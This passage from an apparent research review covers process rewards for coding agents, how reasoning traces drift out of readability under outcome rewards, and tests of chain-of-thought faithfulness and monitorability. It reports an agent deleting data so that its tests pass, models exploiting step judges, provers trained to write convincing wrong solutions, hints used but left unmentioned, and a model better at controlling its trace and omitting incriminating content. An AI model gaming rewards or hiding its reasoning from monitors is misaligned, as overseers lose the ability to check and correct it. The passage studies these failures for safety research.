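| 4. Deletes last year's codes from the database, taking them for leftovers | −1 |
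| 5. Makes the function convert typed codes to capitals | +1 |
| 6. Repeats the check from action 2, which now works, and submits | +1 |

If all the shop's current codes are in capitals, the final tests pass and the run gets a reward of 1. Training then makes all six actions more probable, including the deletion. The step judge catches the deletion, which the tests miss because none of them checks last year's codes.

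Now suppose one current code is stored as "Spring10". After action 5, the function looks for "SPRING10" and rejects the code. A final test tries every current code, so it fails and the run gets 0. The step judge doesn't have the list of codes, so it approves the edit, which is a sensible fix in most shops.

Someone could add a test for deleted data or show the judge the list of codes, but they would have to think of the problem first. The deletion does no lasting damage in training, where the database is a disposable copy, but it might be permanent in a real shop. That is a reason to have actions approved beforehand rather than scored afterwards.

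### Signals from running code

Testing a program can give more information than a pass or a fail. One reward scheme from earlier work gives 1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling (failing to translate into a form the computer can run). This ranks failures by how serious they are, but it still gives the whole program a single score.

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, by Ye, Zhang and colleagues, labels individual lines of code. A model alters or rewrites lines and blocks of a program, and the results of running the changed program serve as labels. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) combines model judges with static analysis, which finds errors in code without running it. For web pages, one judge receives only the user's request and an image of the finished page, so tidy code can't make up for an unreadable layout.

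A critic can also replace the tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) trains a model to read an agent's whole run and estimate the probability that it succeeded. The model is therefore an ORM, even though it reads every step.

*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) covers repairs where the build system shows only whether the code compiles. Code can compile with the original fault still in place, so a run that merely compiles gets at most half the reward, and full reward requires a repair consistent with a known one. A strong model then scores only the runs that compile, rating each step on whether it went in the right direction and produced new information. These scores shift credit between steps, for example from a repeated search to the decisive edit, without changing the run's total reward.

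### Rewarding the reasoning only when the program passes

*Posterior-GRPO* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the reasoning a model writes before its code, but only if the code passes every test. Passing earns 1 point, and good reasoning can add up to 1 more. The reasoning score comes from a reward model trained to prefer the better of two versions of the reasoning about a programming problem. A larger model wrote the original reasoning, then an improved version and a degraded one. The reward model gives the whole trace one score, so the method supervises the process without scoring each step.

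These results are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems, and the average covers nine scores from four collections.

| Training | LiveCodeBench, easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% | 50.4% |
| Tests only | 58.5% | 15.1% | 9.7% | 54.9% |
| Tests and gated reasoning score | 68.3% | 20.8% | 9.7% | 57.4% |

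The reasoning score raised the average by 2.5 points, a plausible but small gain. About two-thirds of it comes from the easy and medium LiveCodeBench problems. The percentages fit sets of 41 and 53 problems, so that share amounts to seven more problems solved.

The evidence for the gate is clearer. When the researchers added the reasoning score to every program's reward, the score rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps while performance stagnated. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed also performed worse than the strict gate. A drawback of the gate is that sound reasoning earns nothing if the program fails, even because of a missing import. The experiments also capped outputs at about 4,000 tokens, far less than reasoning models often write.

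### Ranking the failures

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses judgements to distinguish between failed runs. Its agents fix faults in real software projects, where every attempt at a task may fail. The policy compares pairs of its own failed runs and picks the one that made more progress, based on whether the agent searched the right part of the code, gathered useful evidence and failed in a way it could have recovered from. These preferences become a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so a failed run can never outrank one that passes.

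On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such faults, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 32.1% to 34.7%. A 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 34.4% to 35.5%, a gain within the variation between evaluation runs. Random bonuses of the same size didn't reproduce the gains. The judge is given a reference repair that the acting policy doesn't get, so some of the benefit may come from that information.

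It is less clear that the agents became better at debugging. The share that opened a relevant file before their first edit rose only from 73.3% to 74.8%, and their rate of testing after edits rose only from 30.1% to 31.1%. Wu and colleagues also judge whole runs, so a good search and a bad edit in the same run still get the same credit.

### Why rollout labels become impractical

Rollout labels, which score a step by how sampled continuations turn out, take a lot of work to produce for long runs. For a run of 40 actions, sampling eight continuations from every step would take about 6,240 more actions if each continued run also ended at 40 actions. At ten seconds per action, labeling that one run would take over 17 hours, though a developer could do much of the work in parallel.

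Each continuation also has to start from the same situation. A program can copy a code repository and try different edits on the copies, but it can't restore a live website to its earlier state or take back an email that a customer has read. If the environment responds at random, differences between continuations may also reflect luck, so a reliable label needs more continuations.

### Judging agents' steps

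The simplest alternative is to ask a language model to judge each step. The best of 20 models on *AgentProcessBench*, Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It correctly located the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. The best open model scored 68.5% and 52.0% on these measures. Going by the benchmark's statistics, roughly 63% of steps are correct, so a judge that approved every step would get that share of the labels right. Several smaller models did worse. The two strongest judges leaned towards approval and had particular difficulty with neutral steps, perhaps because the value of a search often becomes clear only later.

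Imperfect step judgements can still help choose among finished runs. On web-research questions with eight runs each, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode picked a successful run 56.6% of the time when it judged only the outcome. Using step labels to choose among the runs it judged successful raised this to 64.2%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the gain would be only four questions, but results improved for all five judges tested.

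PRMs trained on mathematics are poor substitutes for these judges. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a correct tool call and a plausible wrong one. Many of the open models and PRMs for mathematics or web browsing struggled to exceed 55% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Small models trained on tool calls did much better. But the two that learned by imitation lost 20.4% and 13.6% of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task, while one trained by reinforcement learning still improved on them.

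Developers can also check milestones, intermediate states that a successful run should reach. In the shop example, one milestone might be that the agent has reproduced the fault. A program can check some of these with little computation, and the half reward for code that compiles works similarly. Li and colleagues instead give a model milestones as a reference for finding the first wrong step in a failed run. In both cases, someone has to write the milestones, and a good run may take a route that misses them.

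### Scores from a model's own training

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get step scores without labels or rollouts by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. If training made an action more probable, the action presumably helped earn reward. Their "progress advantage" is

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

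where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier one and $\beta$ sets the scale. Suppose the earlier model ran the tests after an edit 10% of the time, and the trained one does so 40% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, running the tests scores log 4, or +1.39. If submitting without testing fell from 50% to 20%, it scores log 0.4, or −0.92.

Implicit PRMs use the same ratio and treat it as a reward. That works when each step fully determines the next state, because the value terms then cancel along a solution. They don't cancel when a tool or a customer responds unpredictably. Oh and colleagues prove that the ratio is still an advantage in that case. Their argument starts from training that rewards results but penalizes drift from the reference model. The best possible policy under that objective satisfies

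$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$$

and taking logarithms gives the score. This advantage takes the drift penalty into account, so it differs slightly from the ordinary one.

The proof assumes that training reached the best possible policy, which outsiders can't verify for a public model. Developers also rarely release the model that reinforcement learning started from. If only the original base model is available, the ratio also reflects whatever the model learned after base training but before reinforcement learning began.

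The researchers had two models make eight attempts at each task and used the score to choose one attempt. The success rates are averages across four agent benchmarks.

| Choice | Gemma 4, 4 billion | Qwen 3.5, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice among eight | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| ThinkPRM, 14 billion parameters | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| One attempt, always taking the most likely token | 33.4% | 54.6% |
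| Average of the eight attempts | 33.1% | 54.7% |

Progress advantage improved on a single attempt only in online shopping and airline customer service. It tied with the single attempt on the benchmark of multi-turn tool calls and did worse on AgentDojo, a set of general tool tasks. The researchers chose how to combine the token scores separately for each task, which inflates the results, though they report that one fixed rule still beat the other methods.

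They also tested whether the score could predict which runs would succeed. On airline tasks, the score beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a judge, for three of four models, but on retail tasks Sonnet did better for three of the four. A capable judge can therefore still be the better choice if a developer can afford one.

Oh and colleagues tested the score on finished runs but did not test it as a reward for further training. The score also reflects the faults of the training it came from. If an agent learned to delete data because the tests still passed, deleting data would score well.

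### Physics, medicine and planning puzzles

PRMs trained on mathematics also transfer poorly to the sciences. Pisano and Navigli tested PRMs on MR-Ben, where a model must find the first wrong step in solutions from several subjects. They also added the million labelled steps from their planning puzzles to the training data. The scores are F1, as on ProcessBench.

| Training data | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine |
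|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own mathematics data | 55.5 | 36.4 | 39.5 | 23.5 |
| The same, plus planning | 56.1 | 36.2 | 42.7 | 26.7 |
| PRM800K | 47.5 | 40.0 | 29.7 | 23.9 |
| PRM800K, plus planning | 53.6 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 25.8 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| *Math-Shepherd*, plus planning | 43.2 | 33.6 | 20.6 | 9.0 |

Planning data helped in most cases, especially when the original labels were weak. In a sample of 100 cases, PRMs trained on it were better at detecting when a solution had set up the problem wrongly, for example by adding an unjustified constraint. The researchers suspect that planning data teaches a PRM to check whether the conditions for a step hold. That would be useful for agents too, but they didn't test it on any. The combined datasets were also larger, so adding another kind of data might have produced some of the same gain. The best medical score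 in their tests was only 35.5.

The more direct approach is to train on the subject itself. VersaPRM, which Pisano and Navigli describe, does this for fields including physics, law and economics, using a language model to label the steps. The accuracy of the labels is limited by that model's knowledge. Experts could instead write a rubric for judging steps. For an experiment, the criteria might include a proper control group and enough participants. A grader could apply these criteria before anyone knows the result.

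### When nobody can check the result

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues recommended process feedback for tasks whose results can't be measured reliably, and Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped it would make AI useful for questions such as long-term forecasts. Four years later, most of the measured gains come from tasks where a program can check the result. *Posterior-GRPO* needs tests before it rewards any reasoning, and Wu and colleagues use tests to separate failures from successes. Even MR-Ben uses solutions in which people could identify the mistakes.

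This is partly because researchers need results to show that a method works. But other kinds of feedback are still needed. Yang and colleagues point out that as tasks approach the limits of expert ability, human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors. The early expectation was therefore right about where outcome rewards would be insufficient, but the evidence doesn't yet show that step rewards provide the missing feedback.

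Researchers could test this by hiding known results during training, rewarding only the steps, and checking the results afterward. The PURE experiments in mathematics came close to this, and every model trained on a PRM alone eventually learned to exploit it. An agent's steps are probably harder to judge than a line of algebra, so a developer with no results to check would have to expect the same problem and might not notice when it started.

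## Whether reasoning stays readable under outcome rewards

People can judge an agent's steps only if they can read them. Outcome-based supervision rewards any text that leads to the right answer, including text that only the model can use. So reasoning traces stay readable only if other influences on their wording keep them that way, and those influences have sometimes been too weak.

### How the wording can drift

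One trace for the shirt problem might read "25% of $40 is $10, so the shirt costs $30, and delivery makes it $35". Another might read "40 qoff 30 +5 35". Both get full marks. If $y^*$ is the right answer to problem $x$, the model's expected reward is

$$\pi(y^* \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ runs over all the traces it might write. A trace's wording matters only through the last factor, the chance that the model gives the right answer after writing it. If both styles work equally well, training favours neither on average, and chance can move the model towards either. If the odd style works slightly better, or just happens to appear in more of the successful attempts, the update makes it more probable.

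In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that when a model is rewarded through answer checks, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), its language can drift without limit while expected reward never falls. They measure drift by how badly the model's probabilities predict what people would write. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples limits drift, because a model that fits the examples can't move arbitrarily far from them. The proof concerns what the reward permits and leaves out any penalty for drifting from a reference model. They accept that a particular fine-tuning run could drift further than a particular run with answer checks.

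### What holds it in place

Pretraining is the first factor that helps keep reasoning readable. A model trained on human text starts out writing like people, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen text that the model sometimes produces. Sullivan and Koller cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

The penalty for departing from a reference copy of the model is often weaker than it sounds. In training R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 rounds. Over 10,400 rounds, the model was therefore penalized only for departing from a version of itself at most 400 rounds old. This limits how fast the wording can change, but not how much it can change over the whole training run.

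Fine-tuning on readable examples is more direct. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the examples DeepSeek used to start R1's training included reasoning from R1-Zero that people had filtered and corrected. After a stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled new traces, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes as sometimes chaotic and difficult to read. It kept those with right answers, removed any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and trained the original base model on the roughly 600,000 that remained. Because the base model had never been through reinforcement learning, starting from it also discarded any habits the earlier stage had left in the weights. Further training that rewards right answers can bring such habits back.

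### Penalties on length

Long traces cost money, so a developer may subtract a little reward for every token. Even a small penalty can have a large effect under GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the penalty is 0.0001 per token, and all four attempts at an easy question are right, two with 1,000 tokens and two with 500. The rewards are 0.90 and 0.95, which GRPO converts to −1 for the long attempts and +1 for the short ones. Wrong and right answers would get the same values in a group split evenly between them. On questions the model always answers correctly, it is therefore trained only to be brief.

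A length penalty will remove some repetition, but it also favours leaving out any step that the network can do without writing it down, and a reader may need that step. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how much traces help a weaker reader, using 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models. For the problems that all 12 had answered correctly, they gave two small models the beginnings of the traces and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. Magistral Small wrote some of the shortest traces, and they helped least. OpenReasoning-32B wrote about eight times as much as Gemma-3-12B, and its traces ranked second for usefulness, while Gemma's ranked seventh. These models differ in many ways besides length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty. Long traces also repeat themselves and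 change direction, which makes them tiring for people to read.

Roytburg and colleagues also report that more accurate models write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. I would not put much weight on this, because their overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, and Kimi K2 Thinking ranks third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

### English, Chinese or both

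R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one trace. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training on both languages. To prevent it in R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

A reasoning trace with a tenth of its words in another language loses 0.1 in reward. The reward measures only which language the words are in, so an incoherent trace written entirely in English would receive the full reward.

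DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained on R1's examples. Language consistency got steadily worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer readable traces.

*Think Natively* (2025) describes a related effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that is supposed to reason in the language of the question. When the researchers removed the language reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. Training seems to have moved the model to the language in which it reasons best, rather than causing it to drift at random.

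Mixing languages is probably the mildest way for reasoning to become harder to read. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people switch languages too. A reader who knows both languages, or has a translation program, can still follow the argument.

### Fragments and jargon

The meaning of some traces is much harder to recover. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that surfaced when METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated the model. Ordinary phrases such as "Now final code steps" appear among fragments like "Ear illusions" and "But forging above", with stray quotation marks between them. It isn't clear that the fragments mean anything, so translation wouldn't help. A single passage doesn't show how often this happens, though.

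Arun Jose looked for such text more systematically in 2025, using an AI judge to find meaningless passages. Sullivan and Koller report that he found them in otherwise valid traces from leading reasoning models. An AI judge can score many traces, but it may accept text that a person can't follow, or it may flag an abbreviation that a specialist would recognize.

Odd vocabulary can also make a text harder to read without making it meaningless. Users call the style of Anthropic's Claude models "Claudish" and have built translators for it. In one example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge".

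Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, published in June, describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Fable 5 has the same weights, so the description presumably applies to it too. Answer-based training could be the cause, but a model that works on more technical problems would also use more technical words. Outsiders can't easily determine the cause. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because the companies provide only summaries of those models' traces.

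### OpenAI's test with a weaker verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured how rewarding only right answers affects readability when everything else stays the same. They used this reward to train a model from the GPT-4 family, which had already learned from human-written mathematics, on grade-school problems. Accuracy rose, but the model began writing longer solutions that solved each problem in several ways. The solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, while still ending in the right answer, despite a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

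Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate as training went on. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most. Because of the 45-second limit, some of the decline must come from the length of the solutions alone, so the result doesn't show how well readers would do with more time.

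The researchers then tried to train a model whose solutions a much weaker model could check. Each round had two stages:

1. A small verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using samples from the starting model and from earlier rounds.
2. The large model, called the prover, trained in two roles. In the helpful role it had to write solutions that were right and convincing to the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it had to write wrong ones that were convincing.

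The sneaky solutions went into the next verifier's training, so that it learned to catch subtler errors. If $v$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that problem, the reward in the helpful role was

$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the answer is right} \\ -v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } v \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct answer gets a reward of −1 if its solution is less convincing than average, so the model can't earn much from correct solutions that the verifier can't follow.

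By the end of training, contractors could check the helpful solutions as well as they had checked the starting model's. The model was considerably more accurate than at the start but less accurate than the model trained on answers alone, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method worked with verifiers that had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training was unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and training with one as large as the prover produced strong solutions that were hard to read.

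The verifier learned only from final answers and gave each solution one score. On these problems, outcome labels were enough to restore readability without any person marking steps. The sneaky role also trains a model to write errors that are hard to spot, which is an uncomfortable by-product.

### When the task is new to the model

Sullivan and Koller suspect that wording drifts mainly when a model has to discover new behaviour. They trained three small models on GSM8K, either with answer checks or by imitating worked solutions, and repeated each run five times. To measure readability, they showed other small models part of a trace, without the question, and asked them to guess the trace's final answer.

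| Model | Right before training | After answer checks | After imitation | Readability with answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8% | 23% | 32% | Lower than with imitation |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | 24% | Lower than with imitation |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | 63% | About the same |

The first column counts a problem as solved if the model's first or last answer was right, because untrained models tend to answer and then invent further questions. Much of what Qwen had to learn was to stop after answering, and its wording barely got worse. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and their traces were harder to follow even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy.

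This fits the hypothesis, but three models and one dataset aren't enough to establish it. The readers had at most about a billion parameters, so their failures don't show that a person couldn't follow the reasoning. The drift was also far milder than in the GPT-5 passage. One Llama trace, for example, confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

Outcome rewards also made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma models harder for models from repeat runs of the same training to follow, compared with training by imitation. A developer who wants one model to monitor another can't assume that a model trained the same way will be able to follow its reasoning.

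### Useful work or a by-product

Unreadable text could be a private shorthand that helps the model reason, or it could be clutter that training never removed. The main evidence for shorthand is Jose's finding, as Sullivan and Koller report it, that removing the illegible parts of traces considerably lowered accuracy. In other experiments they cite, researchers prompted models to compress text until people couldn't read it, and other models could use it with little loss, so unreadable text can still carry information.

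However, removing unreadable text could lower the model's accuracy even if that text meant nothing, because the model has to continue from a trace unlike any it would have written. A fair comparison would also remove the same amount of readable text. Meaningless tokens could still help, because the network runs again for each one and so does more computation before the model answers.

Strange language in a model's reasoning may be only a by-product of training. GRPO gives every token in an attempt equal credit, so it can spread a strange phrase that appeared in successful attempts without contributing to them. Qwen improved greatly without becoming less readable, which shows that better answers don't always need stranger language, and DeepSeek's language reward didn't noticeably reduce performance in mathematics. Repeated runs developed in different directions, but this would be expected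 whether the strange language is a by-product or useful, since useful codes can be as arbitrary as human languages.

My guess is that both happen, often in the same trace. Dismissing an unreadable passage as noise would be a mistake because it might contain a step that matters.

### Whether readability has to cost accuracy

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and suggest that developers may be unable to keep traces easy to monitor without losing performance. The theorem doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because its measure of drift covers answers as well as wording. Suppose people get a problem right 60% of the time. A model writes exactly the solutions that people write, but picks a wrong one with probability only $\varepsilon$. Its drift is

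$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{1-\varepsilon} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{\varepsilon}$$

This is about 1.2 when the model is right 99% of the time and 3.0 at 99.99%, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Yet a person might have written any of the solutions. Sullivan and Koller reply that on tasks people can't solve, a model that kept to human traces would have to give correct answers after incorrect reasoning. But it could also write correct reasoning in ordinary language, as a good mathematician does with a new proof.

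The measured losses in performance are better evidence than the theorem. They were slight for R1's language reward and larger for OpenAI's verifier, and neither experiment rules out a better method that would reduce them.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a frozen, weaker model take over at random points in the stronger model's attempts. If the weaker model can't continue from what the stronger one has written, the reward falls. Of the tokens whose use ordinary GRPO had changed most, 91% moved back towards the weaker model's usage. This keeps the trace predictable to another model, though not necessarily clear to a person.

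*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* trains one model only for correctness and a second to translate the first model's solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. This could work well for verifying a proof, but anyone who wants to know what the first model was doing would still have to read its original solution.

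## Whether the written steps show how the model reached its answer

A model's answer may depend little on its written steps, even when those steps are readable. Suppose a model works out the price of the $40 shirt inside the network before it writes anything, then writes three lines of arithmetic and the answer, $35. If a judge rewards correct lines, training will make the lines correct, but the model would have answered $35 whatever they contained. Rewarding the written steps improves the reasoning behind an answer only to the extent that the answer depends on those steps. Because training updates the network's weights, it may also alter the hidden computation, but nothing steers that change towards better reasoning.

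A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on harder problems it may have to write down an intermediate result and read it back. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that a trace can supply information that the model couldn't get from the prompt in a single pass. Such a trace is part of the calculation, unlike the one in the shirt example, which was written to justify an answer that was already settled. Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects what produced the answer.

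### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to put a hint in the prompt and see whether a model that follows it mentions it in the trace. Anthropic's researchers used hints such as a supposed grading program that accepts only answer A, metadata that lists A as the approved answer, and a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They reported in 2025 that reasoning models don't always mention such hints. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, summarize this study and a similar one from 2023 as showing that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it.

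If a hint changed the answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace has left out a cause, but the written reasoning may still have contributed to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this test assumes a network's computation can be cleanly written out as a step-by-step account.

The test has also become harder to run because many newer models show users only a summary of their reasoning. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* found that models mention wrong hints more often than right ones. Results from right hints are hard to interpret because the model may have solved the question without the hint.

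### Clues that take some work

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that the usual hints are too easy. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing any reasoning, so it has no need to mention the hint. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, including one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a right answer meant it had used the clue. METR also measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing any reasoning.

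When a model couldn't use a clue without writing out its steps, its trace nearly always showed the work. METR examined 21,272 such runs and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Models did not reliably meet a stricter standard, which required the trace to acknowledge the clue, even when the clue was complex. In one example METR invented, a trace works through the clue's calculation but claims that the numbers came from a dream.

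A second model, which saw the question and the trace but not the clue, caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. If only one run in 1,000 used a clue, the second model would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get models to rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

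Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Its researchers compared questions with no hint, questions with a simple hint (a wrong answer in the metadata), and questions with a complex hint (a rule from which the model had to compute the wrong answer). Dhoot repeated the test on 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. The rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it was well above the no-hint baseline for simple hints, but about the same as the baseline for complex ones. A model that ignores a hint also scores near the baseline, so METR's result is stronger evidence that difficult reasoning shows up in the trace.

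### Cutting or changing the trace

Hints test what a trace leaves out. To test whether the answer depends on what the trace contains, researchers can cut the trace short or edit it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut it after each token and measure the probability of the model's eventual answer. If $p_k$ is that probability after $k$ of the $T$ tokens, the dependence score is

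$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.95 from the start scores 0. If the probability is 0.05 for the first half of the trace and 0.95 for the second, the score is about 0.25 (using natural logarithms).

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the answers. The model's dependence on its written reasoning, or trace, fell in 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 in 18. It rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In the tasks with the least useful traces, training the model to answer without reasoning raised accuracy about as much. Outcome training therefore doesn't reliably make a model use its trace, perhaps because many of these tasks don't require one.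 Dependence rose considerably when the model first learned to imitate a small set of good traces.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly change the numbers in a step instead. If someone changes the shirt's discount from $10 to $12 and the model still answers $35, that step had little influence. They test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. They then average the sizes of the two effects on the model's confidence in its original answer. On the MATH benchmark, the average effect was 0.005 or less for over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. Some of these "decorative" steps were self-checks, which a model could write correctly and then ignore.

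The model has to answer immediately after each step, so the method may undervalue a calculation that the model does not need until ten lines later. However, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that many of them were unnecessary.

It is also hard to tell from the text which steps matter. Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts from each point in a trace to estimate how much each step changed the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer (the step's advantage). In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first passage, about the problem's setup, didn't change the chance, but the other, about the position of point A, raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models were poor at identifying such steps. Training models to do so helped, but on solutions with correct answers they still reached only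 10% to 20% of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

A step's advantage can be zero even if the model needs the step. If a model always calculates the discount correctly, doing so never changes its chance of success, even if it needs the discount to find the total. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, but conclude that larger models and reasoning modes help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". That conclusion is too strong because their continuations included written reasoning. A high chance of success at the start therefore shows that the model is reliable, not that it has already worked out the answer.

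### Comparing the trace with the network

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict a model's final answer from its activations over part of a trace. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and a probe is a small model that reads them. The researchers compared the probe with a language model that read the same text and reported whether the reasoning had reached an answer yet.

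On MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the two improved at nearly the same pace. The difference in pace was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

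The reader had to reply "N/A" until the text pointed to an answer, which put it at a disadvantage. But Boppana and colleagues also cut traces short and made the model answer, and got much the same results. The position of a probe matters too. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that activations from the end of a trace may contain information copied from the text, so agreement at that point doesn't show that the stated reason existed before it was written.

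### Enough to catch misbehaviour

A trace can omit a lot and still reveal that a model is cheating. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour, especially misbehaviour, from its trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December, measures it with 13 evaluations of three types:

- **Intervention:** researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and a monitor looks for evidence in the trace of why the model's behaviour changed.
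- **Process:** experts list the few ways to solve a problem, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** the monitor predicts something that researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model hacked its reward.

In almost every setting, monitoring worked much better when the monitor read the reasoning trace than when it read only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. Over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, though OpenAI warned that much larger runs might still reduce it. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to a larger model's performance while being easier to monitor, but it needed more computation. OpenAI trained each model in the size comparison only once.

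The results varied by task. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, where models judge who is in the wrong in everyday conflicts and may simply agree with the user. Du and colleagues found a similar result on Scruples with a small Qwen model. Without a hint, 58% of its traces had at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer.

A trace is also less useful to a monitor if the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their traces, such as writing only in lower case. No model succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI found this reassuring, though it didn't know why the rates were low or whether they would stay low.

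### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at controlling its reasoning trace and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast reports that Astra succeeded in controlling its trace 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% for Sol. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the card as saying that monitorability is significantly lower "across most output token lengths", so shorter traces don't explain the drop.

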